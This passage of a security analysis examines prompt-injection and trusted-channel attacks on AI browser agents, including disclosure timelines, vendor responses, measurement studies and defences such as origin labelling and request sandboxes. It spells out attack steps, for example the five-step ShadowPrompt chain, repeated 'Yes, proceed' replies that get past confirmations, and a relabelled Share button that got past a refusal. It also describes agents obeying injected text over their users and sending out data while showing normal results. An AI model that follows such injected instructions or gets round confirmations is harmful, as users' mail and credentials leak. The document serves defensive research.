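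The table doesn't show that integrated firms respond better. OpenAI, which owned both the model and the browser, is the only firm LayerX credits with fixing BioShocking, but Anthropic also trains its own model, and its fix failed. Perplexity made the most durable fix but also ignored a report. The kind of attack seems to matter at least as much as who owns the model.

### When the firm says it isn't a vulnerability

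Some firms responded to the PleaseFix reports with patches, while others argued that their agents were behaving as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. CTech doesn't say which firms did which. Anthropic's recorded answers are "informative" and "ineligible", neither of which amounts to saying that the behaviour was intended.

The researchers largely agree with the firms on the diagnosis. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told the press that this "is not a bug we can patch away", and his company has repeatedly written that the attacks need no software vulnerability. Bug-reporting programmes are for flaws that somebody can fix. An agent that reads an email and acts on its contents is working as intended, so a report about it doesn't fit the system, and a firm can close the report while the attack still works.

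But calling the behaviour intended gives the firm more to answer for, because it chose that behaviour and can limit it, whereas it didn't want a bug and may not have known about it. If Anthropic intends Claude to read emails from strangers and also to run code in the user's logged-in session, it must show that the combination is safe enough. Nobody else can, since Google can't redesign Claude's JavaScript tool and Gmail can't tell Claude's requests from Maya's.

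When one firm makes both the model and the browser agent, researchers know whom to ask for a fix, but nobody else can make one if that firm rejects their report. After 1Password decided that its product was not at fault, Perplexity could still act, and did. A deployer that rents its model can press the provider for better training or switch to another model. But when Anthropic turned down the reports about Claude in Chrome, the researchers' main remaining option was to publish.

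The firms have a reasonable defence. They have warned since launch that injections can succeed, so they may learn little from a new example of a known weakness. A firm can close a report and still be working on the problem. There is also no single patch to issue, as Zenity accepts. Anthropic added the action classifier to Claude in Chrome eight months after the first report and three weeks after Black Hat, so Zenity's published results don't show how the current product would perform.

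The new classifier might stop the attack, since sending an inbox to a stranger has nothing to do with summarising it. But it might miss the attack because Claude ran code that looked like a routine component, and the classifier would have to identify the code's real purpose. The Drive version could be even harder to catch, because the user had approved a plan that included Drive. Repeating the attacks on the current version could show whether the classifier stops them, but neither Zenity's nor LayerX's report includes such a test. Neither report tests OpenAI's strengthened defences in the ChatGPT app either.

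### Has anyone been attacked for real?

All these attacks took place in tests. The best evidence of injections on the open web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), the source of the figure of one injection per 100,000 web addresses. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches and excluded harmless ones, such as news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 injections, including some found through two other search services.

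Few of the injections found in Common Crawl resemble the researchers' attacks on browser agents. Site operators had placed about 81% of them. Roughly 4,000 of the full set were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and another 3,000 were meant to detect bots. The most common one is an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 were attempts to manipulate somebody's reputation, which is more troubling but much less serious than emptying a mailbox.

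Brave and Zenity planted instructions in comments on sites they didn't own. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl and found only 220 injections in comments and similar user posts, on 127 pages. To test the injections they had collected, they had 13 models summarise pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models were only writing summaries, so these rates don't apply directly to an agent that can click and send messages.

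The scan probably misses the most dangerous attacks. A search for stock phrases won't find instructions disguised as the next step in a newsletter signup, and a public archive doesn't contain the private emails or calendar invitations an attacker would use to reach a particular person. Perplexity's researchers collected pages that a deployed agent had read, and these suggest that agents do encounter injections in everyday use, though the pages don't show how many succeeded.

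None of these studies or disclosures confirms a victim outside a test, though an incident count could easily give the opposite impression. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration as harm that has already happened but also calls it a proof of concept.

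The lack of confirmed victims is only partly reassuring, because a victim might never know. In Zenity's tests, the user whose inbox leaked still got her summary, and the user who lost her password vault got a message that the meeting was settled. Gmail would have recorded the requests as coming from the user's own session. Somebody whose passwords leaked this way might notice months later and blame another breach. The firm that runs the agent has a better chance of finding out, because it can compare what the agent read with what the agent did next. Anthropic, for instance, could look for cases where Claude opened an email and then ran unfamiliar code, if it keeps those records and its privacy promises allow the search.

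## Does owning both parts create weaknesses of its own?

Zenity's researchers had to write an email that fooled the model to empty an inbox through Claude in Chrome. An attacker's job is easier if he can send Claude a message that looks as if Maya typed it, because Claude should do what Maya asks. Such messages can arrive through a trusted channel, a path the agent treats as carrying commands from its user or its maker. Since August 2025, security researchers have reported ways into the trusted channels of agents from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Opera and Perplexity.

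Integrated products have these channels because their parts must work together. Anthropic's website gives new users practice tasks, so it needs a way to start them in the Chrome extension. ChatGPT stores information about its users and uses it in later conversations. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes a design that the security company Forever Security found in five products. One part of the agent runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions, while another runs on the firm's servers and decides what to do. The browser part accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

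Once an attacker can send commands through that page, some of the usual defences become much less effective. Detectors scan the content an agent reads, but the attacker's text now arrives as the user's request. Anthropic's action classifier doesn't help much either, because if the attacker wrote the request to forward a payslip, forwarding it matches the request.

### ShadowPrompt

Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, found an attack of this kind on Claude's Chrome extension and named it ShadowPrompt. The extension, which has more than three million users, accepted messages from any address ending in claude.ai. One type of message, meant for a demonstration to new users, carried a prompt that the extension passed straight to Claude.

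One of those addresses hosted software from another company, Arkose Labs, which supplies the CAPTCHA puzzles that Anthropic uses to tell people from bots. An old version of one Arkose component was still online, with a flaw that the current version didn't have. The attack worked like this:

1. Maya visits a website that the attacker controls. The page contains an invisible frame, which loads the old CAPTCHA component from its claude.ai address.
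2. The attacker's page sends the component new wording for the puzzle. The component accepts it without checking who sent it.
3. The component treats the wording as web page code instead of plain text. The attacker has hidden a script in it, and the browser runs the script as part of the claude.ai address.
4. The script sends the extension a demonstration message containing the attacker's prompt.
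5. The extension sees an address ending in claude.ai and gives Claude the prompt as a request from Maya.

Maya would not have had to click anything or ask Claude for anything. In Koi's demonstration, the malicious website stole a token that gave the attacker lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

The browser's same-origin policy set a better boundary than Anthropic's list of permitted senders. The policy treats claude.ai and the address with the CAPTCHA as separate websites, but the list treated them as one. As a result, Arkose was trusted as part of a product that seemed to have a single owner. An inventory of the agent's parts might well have left Arkose out, since a CAPTCHA has nothing to do with browsing on Maya's behalf.

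Koi reported the attack on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted these messages only from claude.ai itself. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because the flaw in Arkose's component still endangered people with older versions of the extension. Koi reported that flaw to Arkose on 3 February, Arkose fixed it on 19 February, and Koi confirmed on 24 February that both fixes worked. The Hacker News (2026) covered the attack in March, when Koi made it public.

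Anthropic took 20 days to repair its own part. Arkose took 16 days after Koi told it about the flaw, but Koi did not do so until 39 days after the first report.

### The same message, four months later

Anthropic's January fix limited who could send the demonstration message, but the message could still contain any prompt. In April 2026, LayerX used the same type of message in an attack known as ClaudeBleed.

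This time the attacker needed a second extension in Maya's browser, but that extension needed no special permissions. Chrome lets an extension run a script as part of a web page. LayerX's extension ran one on claude.ai, and Claude's extension accepted the script's messages because they came from that address. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) calls this a "fake remote control".

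After January, Anthropic could have truthfully claimed that its extension took these commands only from claude.ai. ClaudeBleed would still have worked, because a site's address doesn't identify everyone whose code is running there.

LayerX still met some resistance from Claude. When Claude asked for confirmation before a sensitive action, the rogue extension kept sending "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead. Claude consistently refused to share an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders, so the researchers changed the label on the "Share" button to "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that. Training can therefore still hinder attackers who have entered the channel, but they start with the user's authority and can answer the agent's questions themselves.

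LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the flaw and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. According to LayerX, the release of 6 May kept that part and added approval steps for certain actions. LayerX got around these steps by opening a new side panel in the mode where Claude acts without asking, even if the user had chosen the more cautious mode.

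Anthropic also restricted what the messages could contain. By July, The Hacker News reported, outside callers could no longer supply their own prompts and could only start one of nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. But Manifold Security found that a rogue extension could start any of the nine by faking a click on a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a user or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check.

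A forged click is much less dangerous than ClaudeBleed, because the attacker can't choose Claude's instructions. In the default mode, Maya would also have to approve the task before Claude read anything. But if she had switched to "Act without asking", Claude would start going through her mailbox at once, so an attacker could send her a hostile email and then forge the click.

Manifold found a related weakness in the approval step. If the address of Claude's side panel contains a certain setting, the panel opens with its permission checks off. TechRadar notes that only Anthropic's feature for scheduled tasks should create such an address, and no outsider can currently create one. Anthropic closed Manifold's report as "informative". If a later bug exposed the setting to outsiders, a forged click could reach Maya's email without the approval box appearing first.

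Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report on forged clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. But The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found that the extension still accepted forged clicks. There was no patch as of 14 July. Manifold says adding one line of code would fix this.

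### A side panel, a link and a memory

Google had a version of this problem in Chrome. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an ordinary extension could insert code into the side panel where Gemini runs. The panel loads the same web app that anyone can open in a normal tab. Extensions are allowed to insert code into the app in a tab, as they are with other web pages, and doing so gives an attacker no special access. In the panel, though, Chrome gives the app access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone, so the inserted code had that access too.

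The attacker took over the powers that Chrome had given to Gemini's page. This didn't require Gemini to do anything, so training it against prompt injection would not have helped. Unit 42 reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

Comet accepted instructions for its assistant as part of a web address. CometJacking, an attack that LayerX reported in August 2025, exploited this by putting a prompt in a link. If a user clicked the link, the attacker could steal data that had already passed through the assistant, such as an email the user had asked it to rewrite. According to LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, the page behind the link didn't have to contain anything malicious.

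CyberInsider reported that Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked both of LayerX's reports "not applicable". A later article by Valasys Media, a marketing site, mentions a patch, but this is weak evidence that Perplexity has fixed the vulnerability.

On 27 October 2025, LayerX published Tainted Memories, an attack that used ChatGPT's memory. It relied on request forgery, an old technique in which a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site. If the visitor is logged in to that site, it may treat the request as hers. LayerX says it could use this technique to write hidden instructions into a user's ChatGPT memory. The instructions would take effect when she later used ChatGPT for something harmless.

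LayerX said the attack worked in any browser but was more dangerous in Atlas because Atlas users were logged in to ChatGPT by default. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the attack. LayerX withheld the technical details to keep criminals from copying the attack, which also makes its account hard to check. Tainted Memories is therefore the least certain of these findings.

### One method, five products

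In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, which applied the idea behind the Gemini flaw to other browser agents. A rogue extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. It used them to insert code into the page that the agent takes its instructions from. According to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, the researchers call this "prompt forcing" and made an agent summarise a user's emails and send them out.

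The Chrome part of BragJack is the flaw that Google had already fixed in January. The new targets were Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, and in all four the extension could control the agent. Comet was the worst, because the extension could also read local files, take screenshots and see browsing history. Zenity had confirmed in February that Perplexity's ban on opening local files worked, so either Forever Security tested Comet before the ban, or the ban didn't cover this route.

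Every firm paid Forever Security a reward, from $600 for the Claude finding to $7,000 each from Google for the Chrome finding and from Perplexity for the Comet one. Perplexity had dismissed CometJacking a year earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on 2 July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account.

| Flaw | Trusted channel | Reported | Public identifier | Last known state |
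|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometJacking | Web address opened in Comet | 27 and 28 August 2025 | None recorded | First "not applicable"; patch mentioned later, no retest reported |
| Gemini side panel | Gemini's page in Chrome's panel | 23 October 2025 | CVE-2026-0628 | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Tainted Memories | ChatGPT's memory | By 27 October 2025 | None recorded | OpenAI could not reproduce it; no fix reported |
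| ShadowPrompt | Any claude.ai address | 26 December 2025 | None recorded | Fixed; Koi confirmed this in February 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed | Any script on claude.ai | 27 April 2026 | None recorded | Free choice of prompts blocked by July 2026; underlying problem remained |
| Forged clicks | Button on claude.ai | 21 May 2026 | None | No patch as of 14 July 2026 |
| BragJack in Edge | Copilot's trusted page | Before July 2026 | CVE-2026-55945 | Fixed on 2 July 2026 |
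| BragJack in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude | Each product's trusted page | Before mid-September 2026 | None | Rewards paid; no fix reported |

### Would any powerful extension have these flaws?

Some of these mistakes have little to do with AI. An attack like ShadowPrompt could also work against a password manager that accepted messages from every address belonging to its maker. Most of the attacks also need a rogue extension, which is dangerous even without an agent to hijack. If Maya has let an extension change every page she visits, as many ad blockers require, it can already read her webmail. Unit 42 points out that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to everyone who had installed them.

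The agent makes such a flaw worse because it can do more on command. An attacker who got into a password manager's channel could use only the functions its programmers had written, but Claude's demonstration message accepted any request in plain English, and Claude could carry it out on any site where the user was logged in. With ClaudeBleed, an extension with no special permissions could reach Gmail, Google Drive and private code on GitHub. With the Gemini flaw, an extension could turn on the camera, which Chrome would not have let it do by itself.

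Owning the model seems to make very little difference to a browser agent's weaknesses. BragJack worked on Edge and Comet, whose makers rely on other firms' models for at least some tasks. Manifold's forged click worked whether the panel was set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Another firm that built its own extension on Claude could make all the same mistakes as Anthropic.

The risk comes from connecting a firm's other products to the agent. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it gave users ChatGPT's existing memory and a permanent login. Google already had a Gemini web app, so it could load it inside Chrome and give it access to the camera. Integrated firms probably do this more than others, because most had a popular chat service before a browser agent. But Perplexity, which mostly rents its models, did the same with its search service.

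### Two reports, one day apart

Zenity reported its email attack on Claude in Chrome the day after Koi reported ShadowPrompt. Both attacks could give a stranger the contents of a Gmail account. Anthropic fixed the extension within three weeks of Koi's report, but Zenity's report was only marked "informative".

ShadowPrompt was much easier to fix. Koi identified a faulty rule, Anthropic replaced it with a stricter one, and Koi tested the replacement. Zenity's email exploited Claude's judgement about whether some code was harmless, and nobody can correct that judgement by editing a line of code. Trail of Bits ran into a similar difficulty with the weaknesses it found in how several agentic browsers separate sites. It did not name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and the firm agree on when to publish.

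But a flaw in code and a persuaded model are harder to separate than the two outcomes suggest. Zenity's attack relied partly on a tool that needed no approval, and Anthropic could have required approval in the extension's code, regardless of how Claude responded to the email. If a firm classifies an attack as persuasion, it may overlook the part that an ordinary patch could fix.

Even plain coding errors don't always get a public identifier. The only two in the table went to flaws in Chrome and Edge, whose makers have published browser vulnerabilities for years. The Hacker News found no identifier or Anthropic advisory for the forged clicks. Companies use these identifiers to find out-of-date software on their employees' computers, so an employer's usual checks might not show that Claude's extension had a problem.

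### Did having one owner speed up repair?

ShadowPrompt is the best evidence that owning both the model and the agent helped. Anthropic could fix the extension without asking Arkose, which protected everyone who had updated. Only the fix to Arkose's part was slow.

The other cases are less encouraging. Google owned both Gemini and Chrome, and its fix took about ten weeks. Anthropic owned everything it needed to stop forged clicks, but had released no patch almost eight weeks after Manifold's report. That fix should not be hard, since it is a one-line change. Some repairs are harder than others, and there are too few cases to compare firms properly.

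The fixes that researchers have described changed which addresses an extension accepts, what a message may contain or how a browser loads a panel. None required retraining a model. Perplexity and Microsoft can make such changes as easily as Anthropic can, because they own their harnesses and browsers. Owning the model helps a firm repair an agent that acts on a hostile email, but it did not help repair these channels.

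When one company owns both parts, it can also be harder to find out why a fix is late. If a supplier is involved, as Arkose was, a researcher can ask both companies. Manifold could see that the faulty code remained eight releases after its report, but only Anthropic knew whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that it had accepted the risk.

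## Can the design of the browser put limits on the claim?

An ordinary browser also has to open any page an attacker might write. Yet people keep their webmail open in one tab while they read strangers' websites in another, and the strangers' code almost never reaches the mail. Browser makers achieved this by writing a rule whose outcome doesn't depend on a page's content, not by testing every page. Similar rules could let a firm prove some claims about browser agents.

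### How the same-origin policy works

Every web page has an origin, which consists of three parts of its address: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number, which identifies a service on that host. Suppose Maya has her webmail open at mail.example and visits prizes.example, where a script asks the browser for the contents of her inbox. The browser compares two origins:

(https, prizes.example, 443) and (https, mail.example, 443)

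The browser refuses because the two origins differ. The comparison is so strict that a page can count as foreign merely because its address starts with https instead of http, or lacks the "www", as examples in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show.

The attacker can write anything on prizes.example, but no wording will change the page's origin. This is why the same-origin policy can hold for pages that nobody has tested. It has had faults because browsers have implemented it in slightly different ways. It also doesn't help when a site lets an attacker insert a script into its pages, because the script then has the site's origin. But programmers can find and correct such faults without guessing what attackers will write next.

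The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. If Maya copies a sentence from an email into a form on another site, the browser lets her. An agent can do the same by reading the email, keeping the text in its input and typing it into the form, and the browser treats the typing as hers. Wang and colleagues point out that injected text works like a script for the agent. It can make the agent carry data from one site to another, which no real script on the page could do.

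### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner investigated how often agents cross this boundary. Besides Claude in Firefox, they tested Brave's Leo, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Copilot in Edge and Comet. They built test pages on two domains, each page with different facts about a fictional Alice. One page said that Alice likes cats. It contained a frame, a window showing a page from the other domain, which said that she likes horses. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary. When an agent failed a test, the researchers repeated it at least three times in new chats, because agents don't always behave the same way.

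Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all mentioned the horses. Leo, Copilot, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not, even when the frame came from the same site as the page around it. Copilot did, however, freely combine text from tabs on different sites. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed only as dots.

To steal data, an attacker also has to get it out. The researchers demonstrated this on Atlas:

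1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site.
2. She asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Text on the page tells the agent to include the frame in its summary and type the summary into a form.
4. The agent does so, and the form submits itself to the attacker.

The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing data from the page around it. That version is more worrying because sites with private data usually can't be loaded in another site's frame, while many sites show advertisements in frames on their pages.

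OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, and the demonstration did use a simplified injection. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow equally simple instructions on a page, so the study shows only that the preconditions for an attack existed in these three. Each could read the foreign frame and act on the page, and a more persuasive injection might have succeeded. The researchers got slightly further with Claude. Text in a frame led it to change the surrounding page with JavaScript, but only after the user had confirmed.

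Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In safety-case terms, adding the agent turned a bounded claim into an unbounded one. They recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

They also describe a problem that requires no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine facts from earlier pages in later answers, and towards the end of the tests Comet listed seven of Alice's animals from memory. If Maya's agent read a fake bank page with a false phone number, it might give her that number weeks later, with nothing in the chat to show where it came from.

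The study's researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had only learned to refuse. Firefox was an exception because it showed the user the exact text it sent to the assistant, and that text left out the frames.

Wang and colleagues measured how often browser agents carry private data from one site to another. In their benchmark, the agent first handles private data on an imitation bank or pharmacy site, for example. It then visits an imitation of a public site such as Reddit, which contains a planted request for that data. Only an exact copy counts as a leak. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. (These tests also confirm that Comet can run on rivals' models.) The rates are far higher than those Anthropic has published, but the benchmark used different attacks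 and didn't test Claude in Chrome.

Data can also cross from one site to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and type the summary into a text box. When the page contained a frame with private data from another site, the data ended up in the box every time.

### Tracking where the text came from

To repair this, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which attaches a label to everything the agent reads. Text from Maya's webmail gets the mail site's origin as its label. When the agent combines pieces of text, the result inherits all their labels. If a new text d draws on a set J of earlier pieces, its labels are

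O(d) = ⋃ O(j), for all j in J

Before the agent types d into a page, SOPGuard compares these labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the agent and asks the user.

It is hard to tell which pieces of earlier text the agent used to write a new one. If SOPGuard treated each new text as drawing on everything the agent had seen, it would raise an alarm almost every time the agent moved between sites. Instead, it prompts the agent's own model to label the pieces it used. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, these labels overlapped with human annotators' labels by at least 95.5%.

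SOPGuard stopped every leak in the benchmark and made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. Wang and colleagues found no measurable loss in how well BrowserOS did its tasks. However, even without SOPGuard, BrowserOS scored only 0.16 to 0.53 out of 1 on the three general benchmarks, so this result may not hold for an agent that usually succeeds.

The comparison of origins is as reliable as the browser's own, but the labels are not, because the model assigns them after reading the attacker's text. An attacker could try to write text that makes the model label a bank balance as having no specific origin. Part of the claim is therefore still unbounded.

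SOPGuard would not protect Maya's payslip either. The hostile email, the payslip and the button that forwards it are all on the mail site, so every label matches. An origin identifies only the site that delivered a text, so in a mailbox it can't be used to tell who wrote it.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

A rule against forwarding would protect the payslip, but such a rule is hard to write for clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. An order on Amazon produces a recognisable request, however the agent reached the button.

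This works only if someone writes down what each request means. Meng and colleagues want websites to publish an "agent sitemap" that lists and describes their requests, along with rules such as "allow a purchase up to a set amount". Before the agent opens any page, a model chooses the rules that fit the user's task. Its only input is that task and the available rules, so no web page can influence the choice. The user confirms the chosen rules, and the sandbox then blocks everything they don't allow.

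To test the sandbox, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that did what a completely hijacked agent might do on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. For example, scripts tried to delete projects or steal access tokens. The sandbox blocked all 12. This is better evidence than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacks were. But it covers only one website and two simple tasks. Browsing took 7% longer with a map of 100 requests and 15% longer with 300.

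Meng and colleagues found that leading models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks. For shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a spending limit, the models got both the rules and the value right in 81% to 97% of cases. A mistake could block something Maya wanted or permit something she didn't, but Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many complete tasks the sandbox would spoil. The sandbox also rejects vague requests, so it would refuse "buy a coffee maker" until she named a shop.

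A hijacked agent can still do anything the rules allow. If Maya lets it comment on GitLab, it can post her secrets in a comment.

### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal's INTACT instead limits what each piece of a page can cause. It shows the model one element at a time, such as a paragraph or a button. The model also gets the user's request and a list of the steps so far, without the text of other elements. The model decides whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select something. The harness applies the answer to that element only, and only if the element supports the action.

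Even if the white text in Maya's email completely controlled the model's decision, the model couldn't press "Forward", because it would be deciding only about a paragraph, which has no buttons to click.

Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an agent that had already been fooled. A planner that read the whole page at once followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and those would at most have triggered a request for the user's permission, which INTACT requires before it acts on anything from a third party. These requests would rarely interrupt ordinary work, since 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks would have needed none.

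INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan, though, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. INTACT also roughly doubled the cost, to just under half a cent per task.

A model acting as judge rated the ordinary plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable in 3.7% of tasks. This figure may understate the loss, because the judge gave no verdict on about a third of the plans and Iqbal didn't carry any of them out. INTACT's planner also can't compare values in different elements, as an agent must to find the cheapest flight.

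INTACT has another gap because it trusts whatever a site itself delivers. It would probably treat the delivery notice in Maya's mailbox as the mail site's own content. The hidden paragraph couldn't get anything forwarded, but a link in the same email could contain an instruction to click it, and INTACT might let the model do so without checking with Maya first. Iqbal also didn't test summaries, which require a model to read text from many emails together.

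### What do the firms actually offer?

Google's design for Chrome is the closest to this research. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each task, those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides which sites belong on the lists. Chrome doesn't show Gemini any frame from a site that is on neither list.

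Chrome also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Ordinary code also checks any web address that Gemini writes and allows only known, public ones. Without this check, an attacker could make the agent put private data in an address and open it, as Zenity did with Comet.

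Chrome's code enforces the lists, but a model decides what goes on them. That model doesn't read the page, which makes it harder to manipulate than one that does, but it evaluates proposals from a planner that has read the page. Google also started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act. That may be why Gemini could still read the horses in a frame from another site a few weeks later.

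Chrome uses a frame's origin to decide whether to hide it, but Iqbal points out that advertisers and other third parties often run scripts that write directly into a site's own page. The browser treats their text as the site's. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

OpenAI's simplest limit in Atlas was logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's logins. In December 2025, OpenAI recommended this mode for any task that doesn't need an account. For other tasks, it advised users to log the agent in only to specific sites. An agent that isn't logged in to Maya's mail can't read her payslip, whatever instructions a page contains, but it also can't summarise her emails.

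Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, goes further by restricting browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It also turns off agent mode. OpenAI says it disables some features because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them, and the browser agent seems to be one of these. The setting became available to organisations in February 2026 and began reaching personal accounts in June.

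Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because it cuts off the attacker's way of getting data out and doesn't rely on an AI system to do so. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI warns on its help page, which he quotes, that injections can still affect the accuracy of an answer in Lockdown Mode.

Anthropic's main limits are permissions for individual sites. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can see which sites they have told Claude always to allow, and can withdraw that permission. Administrators on the Team and Enterprise plans can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites. This restriction supports a bounded claim, provided the extension's code enforces it.

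Anthropic also blocks some categories of site for all users, such as those with pirated content, although its *Using Claude in Chrome safely* says the block probably misses some sites. Early in 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner listed banking among the blocked categories. Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, so Anthropic appears to have relaxed this limit. Because these limits can change, any claim about what an agent can't do needs to state the agent's version and the date.

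### One claim, written both ways

Suppose Maya wants an agent to research coffee makers anywhere on the web and buy one at a single shop. The firm might claim:

*The agent will not follow an attacker's instructions on any page it reads.*

Let x be everything the agent has read and a(x) the action the model then proposes. This unbounded claim requires a(x) to serve Maya for every possible x. The firm could claim this instead:

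*Whatever the agent reads, it can act only at this shop.*

Now the harness carries out a(x) only if a(x) is in A, the set of permitted actions that the firm or Maya fixed before the agent read anything. Anyone checking the claim can ignore x.

Reading needs limits too, because opening a page sends its address to whoever runs the site. The agent could leak Maya's home address simply by opening a link that contained it. The firm could avoid this by letting the agent open only known public pages, as Chrome does, or stored copies, as in Lockdown Mode. Permission to use the whole shop is also too broad, since the agent could do much more there than buy a coffee maker. A more careful version would be:

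*Whatever the agent reads, it can open only known public pages outside the shop, without Maya's logins. At the shop, it can search, fill the cart and place one order of at most $50, to the delivery address Maya has already saved.*

Several things can still go wrong:

- A fake review persuades the agent to buy a bad coffee maker for $49.
- The rule misses a way to order, as Atlas's block on the purchase button missed Amazon's shopping assistant.
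- The code counts orders incorrectly. Meng and colleagues warn that a limit of $50 per order would allow two carts of $49 each.
- The code that recognises the shop contains a mistake, like the rule that accepted any address ending in claude.ai.
- The agent gives Maya false information from a page, or remembers it and uses it in a later task.

The claim doesn't rule out a bad purchase, but if the code is correct, it limits the loss to $50. A firm could compare that loss with the value of the service, or promise to refund it. It can't do the same for the claim that "the agent usually ignores attackers", because nobody knows how much the exceptions might cost.

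A claim like this is much harder to write for an agent that answers Maya's emails. Even if the firm let the agent write only to people who have emailed her, the agent could still reply to the attacker and attach the payslip, because he has emailed her.

### Which firms can enforce these limits?

Different limits require control of different parts of the system.

| Limit | Browser's owner | Maker of an extension | Help from websites |
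|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts only on listed sites | Can enforce it | Can enforce it for its own agent | None needed |
| Model never sees frames from unlisted sites | Can enforce it | Can enforce it if it also hides them in screenshots | None needed |
| Harness knows which party wrote each element | Can record it out of reach of the page's scripts | Harder, because scripts on the page may interfere with the record | None needed |
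| Agent can't send mail, or can spend only a set amount | Can block the requests | Can block them if no other extension interferes | Someone must say what each request means |

If a firm owns the browser, nothing in the browser prevents it from enforcing any of these limits. OpenAI can therefore enforce them in its desktop app. In Chrome, OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict only their own agents, and other extensions could interfere. Anthropic could offer stronger guarantees in Cowork's browser than in Claude in Chrome, even with the same model in both.

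None of these limits requires the firm to have trained the model. Meng and colleagues built their sandbox as a Chrome extension that works with any agent, and Iqbal used a commercial model through its standard interface. A firm that owns its browser but uses another company's model is therefore better placed to make bounded claims than one that owns its model but works through another company's browser.

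The rules that would protect a mailbox or a bank account depend most on the websites. Meng and colleagues expect sites to write the maps to protect their users, and compare the work to writing documentation for programmers. Iqbal is sceptical because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and often adopt them only in part. Outsiders could write the maps instead, as volunteers do with the lists that ad blockers use, but they would have to update them whenever a site changed. If a map is missing or wrong, the sandbox adds nothing to the agent's existing protection.

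Google could avoid this problem for its own services. When Maya reads Gmail in Chrome, Google controls the browser and knows what every Gmail request does. Without help from any other company, it could guarantee that an agent sends no mail when she asks it for a summary. To make the same guarantee for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic would have to work out what each Gmail request does and keep up with every change Google made.

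## What does the firm leave to users, customers and websites, and what does the law say?

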